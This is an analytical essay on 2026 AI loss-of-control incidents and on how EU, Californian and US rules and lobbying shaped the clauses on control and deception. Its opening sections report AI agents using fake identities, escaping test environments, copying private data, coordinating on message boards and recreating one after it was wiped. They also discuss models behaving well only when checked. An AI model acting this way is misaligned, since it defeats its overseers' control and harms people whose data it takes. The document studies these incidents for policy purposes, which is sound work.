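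Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) in September that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". He was commenting on the wiki case, and he is probably right about it, because no one has reported an injury or an attempt to deceive OpenAI. It is less clear whether the laws would cover the Hugging Face incident.

### Scheming or persistence?

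Marius Hobbhahn told senators that scheming models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. The fake identities in AISI's test fit the deception part of that description. It is more doubtful that the agents were pursuing other goals, since they were still trying to solve the problem AISI had set them.

OpenAI and AISI both emphasise persistence. By their accounts, the agents had learned to keep going, had difficult or impossible tasks, and worked with the ordinary safeguards off. During the Hugging Face attack, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

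The best evidence against this explanation is that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments meant to help the group. OpenAI also found that some had stopped considering their own task and were collecting whatever access might be useful to the others. An agent that only wanted a high score would have no obvious reason to do this. But METR found that the recruited agents often had little computing budget left, and that recruiters told some of them the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had nothing to lose.

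cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from a European think tank, argues that cheating for a better score is not the whole story. It considers fixing a single flaw insufficient, because a system may find a different way to repeat the same misbehavior. This did happen, because agents set up a new message board within days of OpenAI wiping the old one. It does not show that they were defying OpenAI, however. The agent that started the main board did not even know about another that agents had created five hours earlier. It seems to have repeated a habit from training.

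The most serious criticism of research on scheming came from AISI staff. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compared it with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Those researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to animals and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues warned that scheming researchers risked repeating these mistakes. A striking transcript does not show how often a behavior occurs, and calling the behavior scheming assumes an intention that the experiment was supposed to establish.

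Apollo's December 2024 paper contained a partial answer. Most of its experiments strongly urged models to pursue a goal, but Apollo also found that models schemed in rare cases when they had a goal without such urging. AISI's own incident was a stronger answer. AISI described it as the first time it had seen autonomy and deception so clearly "without specific prompting, in the real-world". The October replay was also the kind of controlled comparison the critics wanted, since the staff changed one fact and counted the attacks.

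This counters the criticism that researchers had talked their models into deception. It does not show how common the behavior is, and AISI acknowledges that it cannot say how likely the behavior would be outside such tests. There is good evidence that models will deceive to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that any of them has a lasting aim of escaping human control. The danger may not depend much on whether they have such an aim. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

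### Which legal duties depend on motive

Most of the duties already in force apply whether or not a model schemed. Providers must meet their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act regardless of why a model acted as it did. The first half of the Code's definition, about directing, modifying and shutting down a model, does not mention motives.

California also requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the group had misread it. A court settling the dispute would have to decide what the company had promised, but would not need to consider the model's aims.

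Motive matters more under SB 53's clause on deception, because "to subvert" describes a purpose. It would matter a great deal under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition of scheming, and it already does under criminal hacking laws that require intent.

The cause of the attack also affects whether a company has done enough to reduce a risk. OpenAI is now training models to stop and ask for clarification when a task is broken, which is sensible if impossible tasks caused the attack. If the models were instead hiding other objectives, the same training might only teach them to behave well when they expect someone to check. A regulator would then want independent monitoring as well as better test scores.

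### The AI Office's first cases

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The office had a small staff. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had told a member of the European Parliament that it employed over 140 people, including more than 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

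The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Virkkunen later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

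OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. On 9 October the European Commission convened its panel of scientific advisers to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models". The Commission was already using the Code's term for such events, though it had made no legal finding about them.

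Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson would publicly confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

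The biggest legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider's duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out that the Act is built around placing products on the market, so it is unclear how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. OpenAI's internal model was never for sale. The Commission has a stronger case with GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model's agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public data set. If EU customers could already use the model in July, OpenAI would find it harder to describe its part in the attack as research on an unreleased product.

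The AI Office's strongest powers are to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, which would achieve little here because OpenAI has already deactivated the internal model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators should focus on preventing the next incident, and suggested that they might restrict models' internet access until companies fix safety problems.

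The duty to report incidents may be easier to enforce. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. OpenAI did report the German wiki incident, though The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the case fits neither of the Code's categories of security breach and serious harm. Article 55 requires companies to report "without undue delay". The agents had taken over the wiki in the spring, but the Commission would not disclose when it received the report.

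## Scientists' warnings and industry lobbying compared

People who have studied or fought over these rules explain the control clauses in four ways. Some credit scientists' warnings. Some think AI companies promoted distant dangers to win rules that suited them, while others think the companies mainly worked to weaken the duties. A few point to the wealthy donors who fund AI safety research and advisers in government. All four explanations could be true of different provisions, but we would expect to find different evidence for each in the documents.

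### Four explanations of the control clauses

Legislators and campaigners tend to credit scientists with shaping the rules. According to AI News' *Anthropic backs California’s AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition*, Scott Wiener said that Governor Newsom's expert panel had helped to shape SB 53. ControlAI makes a similar claim about British politicians, though it has an interest in believing that its briefings work. If they are right, the rules' clauses should contain scientists' phrases, appear soon after the warnings and remain despite companies' objections.

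Some people suspect that companies talk about runaway machines for their own benefit. President Trump voiced a version of this suspicion in his "hoax" post. The academic version is regulatory capture, in which rules come to reflect what an industry wants. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators in a hurry to protect the public from technology may expose the public to capture instead. According to the paper, an industry has more money than the general public and cares more about the details, and in a fast-moving field it also knows more than its regulators. If this view is right, one would expect companies to have proposed control clauses themselves, and the rules to give them some advantage.

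There is little sign that large AI companies gained the most obvious advantage, a rule that small competitors can't afford to follow. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, and the AI Act's threshold spares most start-ups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and have more often exploited rules that already existed. The EU's Code of Practice fits better with a subtler advantage, which is to draw attention away from harms that models already cause. It made work on loss of control compulsory but left companies to decide whether discrimination was a systemic risk.

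The watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl think companies have mainly weakened the rules. Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports their claim that big technology companies were largely responsible for the Digital Omnibus, the package that postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. If companies also weakened the control clauses, the definitions should have survived while the duties shrank, and the cuts should match the companies' requests.

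The theory that donors set the agenda for AI policy became well known in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. If the theory is right, the people these donors paid should have helped draft the rules or worked closely with those who did.

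### Money, meetings and fellowships

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl measure lobbying in Brussels by adding up what organisations declare in the EU's transparency register. The press covered their 2025 study in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* and TechCentral.ie's *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation* (2025). Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (2026) describe a narrower 2026 study. The American election figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and the donor figures come from Politico.

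| Figure | Period | Source | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| €151 million on lobbying by 733 digital-industry groups, up from €113 million in 2023 | 2025 | Agence Europe and TechCentral.ie | How much of it concerned AI; anything the groups did not declare |
| 890 full-time lobbyists; 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs | Meetings: first half of 2025 | Digital Watch | How many meetings were about AI, and what anyone asked for |
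| €73 million on lobbying by large technology companies | 2025 in The Brussels Times, 2026 in Agence Europe | Both | Organisations that declare less than €1 million a year |
| $125 million that Leading the Future, a political fund, planned to spend on candidates who favour lighter regulation | 2026 elections | Bloomberg Government | What it actually spent |
| $20 million from Anthropic to Public First, which backs candidates who favour safety rules | February 2026 | Bloomberg Government | Money from other donors |
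| Salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows | October 2023 | Politico | Which texts the fellows worked on |
| Over $15 million from Open Philanthropy to RAND, a research institute | 2023 | Politico | How much was for AI and how much for biosecurity |
| $665 million in cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute | 2021 | Politico | How much the institute spends in a year |

Most of this money came too late to influence the control clauses. Biden signed his order in October 2023, and the EU's negotiators settled the AI Act that December. In Brussels, only the €113 million spent in 2023 falls within the right period, and it covers lobbying on every digital subject, from online advertising to app stores. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) lists Meta as the biggest spender, at €10 million a year, but Meta has many reasons to lobby the EU that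 have nothing to do with AI models.

Spending is also a poor measure of access. OpenAI declared only $260,000 in federal lobbying in 2023, according to MIT Technology Review, and $1.76 million in 2024. Yet in 2023 Altman testified to the Senate and met Rishi Sunak, neither of which would have cost much.

The meeting counts are more useful because they cover the first half of 2025, when the drafters were still revising the Code of Practice. Digital Watch notes that AI regulation and the Code were often on the agenda. These meetings could have helped companies win the lighter duties to publish safety reports that appeared in the March draft. If any company asked for loss of control to be taken off the compulsory list, it did not succeed.

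Advocates of AI safety also have substantial money, so this was not simply a contest between penniless scientists and rich corporations. The cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute was several times what the whole digital industry spends on lobbying in Brussels in a year. The comparison understates the industry's resources, since companies spend their budgets every year and the institute can spend the gift only once.

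Only the RAND grant can be traced to a particular text. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order, including its reporting requirements for the most powerful models. The report is good evidence of access but weaker evidence that the donors decided the order's contents. Foundations usually fund people who already agree with them, so RAND's researchers may have held these views before they received the money.

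### What studies of capture have found

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to count instances of regulatory capture in AI policy. The researchers drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, private meetings, and officials moving to jobs in industry, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Members of the team had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits.

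Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They resolved every disagreement through discussion, so the result depends a good deal on judgement. It also depends on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the team collected but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The definition of capture is also broad, as it includes breaking copyright or privacy law, which may have no effect on what legislators write.

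Birhane and colleagues also sorted the arguments supporting each kind of capture into 11 groups. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16% of articles, and that it is red tape, in 15%. None of the 11 was about catastrophic risk. This counts against the idea that companies got their way by frightening legislators, especially as 26 of the Reuters stories came from October 2023 to February 2024, which included the Bletchley summit. The evidence is not conclusive, because the people reading the articles for the study would hardly have seen a company's warning about extinction as an argument for leaving the company alone.

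They do not say whether the mechanisms they found changed any rule, but they write in passing that the Code of Practice "was diluted at each stage" until protections for human rights were optional. This is only partly right, because the final text restored a little of the protection against discrimination, and the definition of loss of control grew more detailed.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which subjects officials pay attention to), and 13 mentioned advocacy. The experts worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that puts too much emphasis on some goals. The last worry could apply to control clauses. Such interviews are a good guide to what informed people suspect, but the experts could be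 repeating one another.

Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, looked for influence in the outlook of the rules. Technosolutionism is the habit of treating social problems as technical ones that the right tools or procedures can fix. The two researchers compared the AI Act and the Code of Practice with ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. They read each text closely and sorted passages under eight headings, including hoped-for futures, risks and who is responsible.

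Oleart and Flores Moleón found that the 2019 guidelines treated ethics as a continuing debate that should involve the public and cover the environment. The Code replaces much of this with model reports, evaluations and version records that companies produce themselves under the AI Office's supervision. They conclude that big technology companies now help make the rules they are supposed to obey. They call the Act's talk of "human-centric" AI "political bullshit" because nobody specifies which humans should be at the centre.

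The change they describe is real, but they give little evidence that it came from Silicon Valley. They compare three EU texts and rely on earlier research for the companies' outlook. The EU has also required technical files and safety assessments for machinery and medical devices for decades, so the emphasis on documentation could just as well have come from Brussels. They see significance in the Act never mentioning Big Tech, although laws normally define kinds of company without naming any. And the Code requires a company to hold back a model if it can't make the risk acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that technology can fix everything.

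### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, which has warned about loss of control for years, proposed rules about it twice in 2026. The first proposal, the public *Advanced AI Framework* of June (Anthropic, 2026), named four risks that developers should have to test for: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Its definition of a reportable incident includes a model that deceives its developer, in almost exactly the words of SB 53.

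These rules would apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and have either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as meeting these thresholds. Anthropic was therefore asking for rules that would bind it. It also asked Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

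The second version was confidential until Politico published it on 16 October. Anthropic had been showing a draft bill to congressional offices, and safety campaigners were dismayed by how little it would let the government do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry".

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the danger were foreseeable, imminent and at least as severe as SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk requires. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference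 to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard this standard is to meet. OpenAI's agents had arguably escaped its control, but nobody was hurt. To block the model, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that something far worse was about to happen.

The draft was also weaker than the June framework on who checks the companies. In June, Anthropic wanted the government to explore licensing evaluators, and suggested assigning them to developers at random so that companies could not pick a lenient one. Under the draft, evaluators would certify themselves and could take money from the companies they evaluate, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer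 the least demanding audit at the lowest price.

By October, critics of Anthropic's draft said it fell short of the FRONTIER Act. When the act's sponsors published an early version in June, a safety group had complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported. Hashim did find parts of Anthropic's draft better than the act, including its provisions on company security and on failures to contain a model.

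Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the June ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply at length. Cimino said the thresholds came from California law and that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". He promised to rewrite the part on state laws. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task.

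Mowshowitz thinks the draft put Anthropic's business interests first. Hashim suspects that too, but also thinks Anthropic wanted protection from an executive branch that had already singled it out. A company can fear both uncontrollable models and an unpredictable government, so the draft doesn't show that its warnings are insincere. But a confidential text is usually better evidence than a public one of what a company will settle for. Both of Anthropic's texts name loss of control as a danger, and the confidential one would make it much harder for the government to act on that danger.

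### Five provisions compared

The table applies the four tests of influence to five provisions. "The belief" refers to the belief that a model might escape, resist or deceive the people in charge of it.

| | Recital 110 | EU compute threshold | Loss of control in the Code | Definition in Biden's order | SB 53's deception clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Nobody on record; the words come from the G7 and Bletchley | AI governance researchers; Altman recommended the method to US senators | The independent drafters, including Bengio | Nobody on record for the phrase; RAND reportedly worked on the related duties | Nobody on record for the clause; Newsom's experts had warned of deceptive models |
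| Who opposed it | Nobody on record | Google and DigitalEurope disliked the special tier; three governments wanted self-regulation | Hugging Face; civil society objected to the priority it got over discrimination | Republicans, who opposed the order as a whole | Trade groups fought the bill, but not this clause on record |
| What changed | Almost nothing | 10^26 became 10^25 | One line became a long definition | Nothing until Trump revoked the order | Legislators added that the deception must show materially increased risk |
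| Wording | Fourteen identical words and a copied punctuation mistake | The first figure matches a July 2023 paper and Biden's order | Combines two items from the recital | Similar to scientists' warnings, but no exact source | Similar to the experts' report in substance only |
| Timing and access | The EU had helped to agree both source texts | The paper came four months before the EU proposal | Specialists held the pen; companies had their own workshops | Scientists and companies had both advised Washington that summer | The report came three weeks before the July draft |
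| Reasons given at the time | "International approaches" had identified the risks | To cover the frontier models of the day | Other frameworks recognised the risk, and companies could test for it | None for this phrase | Committee staff cited the report and laboratory tests |
| Would it exist without the belief? | Not the words on self-replication | Probably | No | Perhaps, since people can also use a model to deceive | No |
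| Strength of the evidence | Strong for the source texts, weak for any person | Moderate for researchers, weak for the belief | Strong for specialists as a group | Weak | Strong for the belief, moderate for the experts |

No company is on record asking for any of the four provisions that deal directly with control or deception. This counts against the view that companies planted them, though much of the drafting took place in private. The compute threshold comes closest to a company's suggestion, but OpenAI gained little from it in Europe, where GPT-4 was the clearest example of a model that exceeded it.

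The best evidence of scientists' influence comes from provisions that they helped write or that officials justified by citing their report. When politicians or civil servants drafted the text in private, as with Recital 110 and Biden's order, the documents show at most where the wording came from.

### Who named the risks and who set the duties

These findings could be reconciled if warnings determined which risks the rules name and lobbying determined how heavy the duties are. California and New York fit this explanation very well. Legislators in both states kept or added clauses on control and deception while making the duties lighter, and in California some of the cuts match written requests from trade groups. Anthropic's draft follows the same pattern, though in that case the same company both warned of the risks and lightened the duties.

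The first problem with this comparison is that companies also warned of risks. OpenAI commissioned the test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself, Altman recommended such tests to the Senate, and seven companies accepted self-replication as a risk before any government put it into a legal text. If warnings led governments to include it, some of those warnings came from industry.

Scientists also made the duties more demanding. The specialists who wrote the Code of Practice required outside evaluation and precautions against models that hide their abilities. Companies had access to the drafters throughout, but they either did not try to remove these duties or tried and failed.

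Lobbying for lighter duties has failed in other cases too. In July 2025 nearly 50 heads of European companies asked for a two-year pause on parts of the AI Act, including its rules for general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026. The companies therefore got more relief from the high-risk rules, which are meant to protect people such as job applicants and students, than from the general-purpose rules, which cover loss of control.

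Companies also contested definitions when a duty depended on them. Trade groups in California objected to the phrase "limited human intervention", and legislators narrowed it. Nobody needed to fight Recital 110, because it imposes no duty. This suggests a simpler explanation, that companies resist whatever is likely to cost them money. Naming a risk usually costs them nothing, so scientists had few opponents in the argument they seem to have won.

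Cost can't fully explain companies' positions, because companies with similar costs disagree. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported the AI safety provisions in a state bill, alongside the campaign groups Encode and Secure AI Project, while OpenAI objected to them and pointed legislators to an Illinois bill (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). The two companies may hold different beliefs about the danger, or Anthropic may value a reputation for caution more than OpenAI does.

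Lobbying did not cause every change in the duties. Trump revoked Biden's order as part of a general campaign against regulation, and British ministers delayed their bill partly to stay aligned with the US government. Companies may well have welcomed both decisions, but that is not evidence that lobbying caused them.

By 2026, cyber incidents had given legislators a reason to worry that came from neither scientists nor lobbyists. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes much of Congress's concern about loss of control to recent incidents of this kind. In July 2026, agents broke into a company's servers, and an explanation of a bill from that autumn based only on the number of open letters or lobbyists would leave this out.

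### Why scientists and industry are not separate camps

Scientists are hard to compare with industry because some people belong to both groups. Amodei and Hassabis are scientists who run AI companies, and Hinton worked for Google until 2023. In her list of witnesses at the Senate's hearings, Leach puts both Bengio and Gary Marcus under "Academia, Tech Industry", though neither was there to represent a company. How much of the testimony counts as industry influence depends heavily on how such witnesses are classified.

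The organisations on the two sides also overlap. ARC was independent of OpenAI but could test GPT-4 only with OpenAI's permission. Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, co-led the expert group whose report supported SB 53. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Critics of the donors see this funding as a conflict of interest. It also makes the critics' explanation hard to separate from the explanation that companies promote distant risks, because some of the same money is behind both.

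Donors also support the other side of the argument. Birhane and colleagues thank the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate and part of the Omidyar Group for supporting their laboratory. This funding is not a reason to dismiss their findings, and the same is true for researchers whose grants come from people worried about extinction. The source of a grant is a reason to check the work carefully, but it doesn't show whether the work is right.

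AI companies and their executives have funded opposing sides in American elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supports Leading the Future, while Anthropic gave $20 million to the other side. A legislator who wanted to do what the industry asked would have had to choose between the two sides.

Some of the most effective warnings now come from people leaving AI companies. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that people who build AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that this jolted some members of Congress. Gold's sources thought only one safety bill could pass before 2027, the one Amy Klobuchar was negotiating with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. In 2023 Klobuchar had asked witnesses mainly about elections and fraud.

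It is hard to say whether a warning like this comes from science or from industry. The researcher knew what was happening inside the company from working there, and legislators listened partly because the researcher had quit. Bengio would like more people to quit, and in October the news site Transformer covered his views under the headline "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Those who take his advice will be freer to speak to legislators, but they will soon know less about the newest models than the colleagues who stayed.
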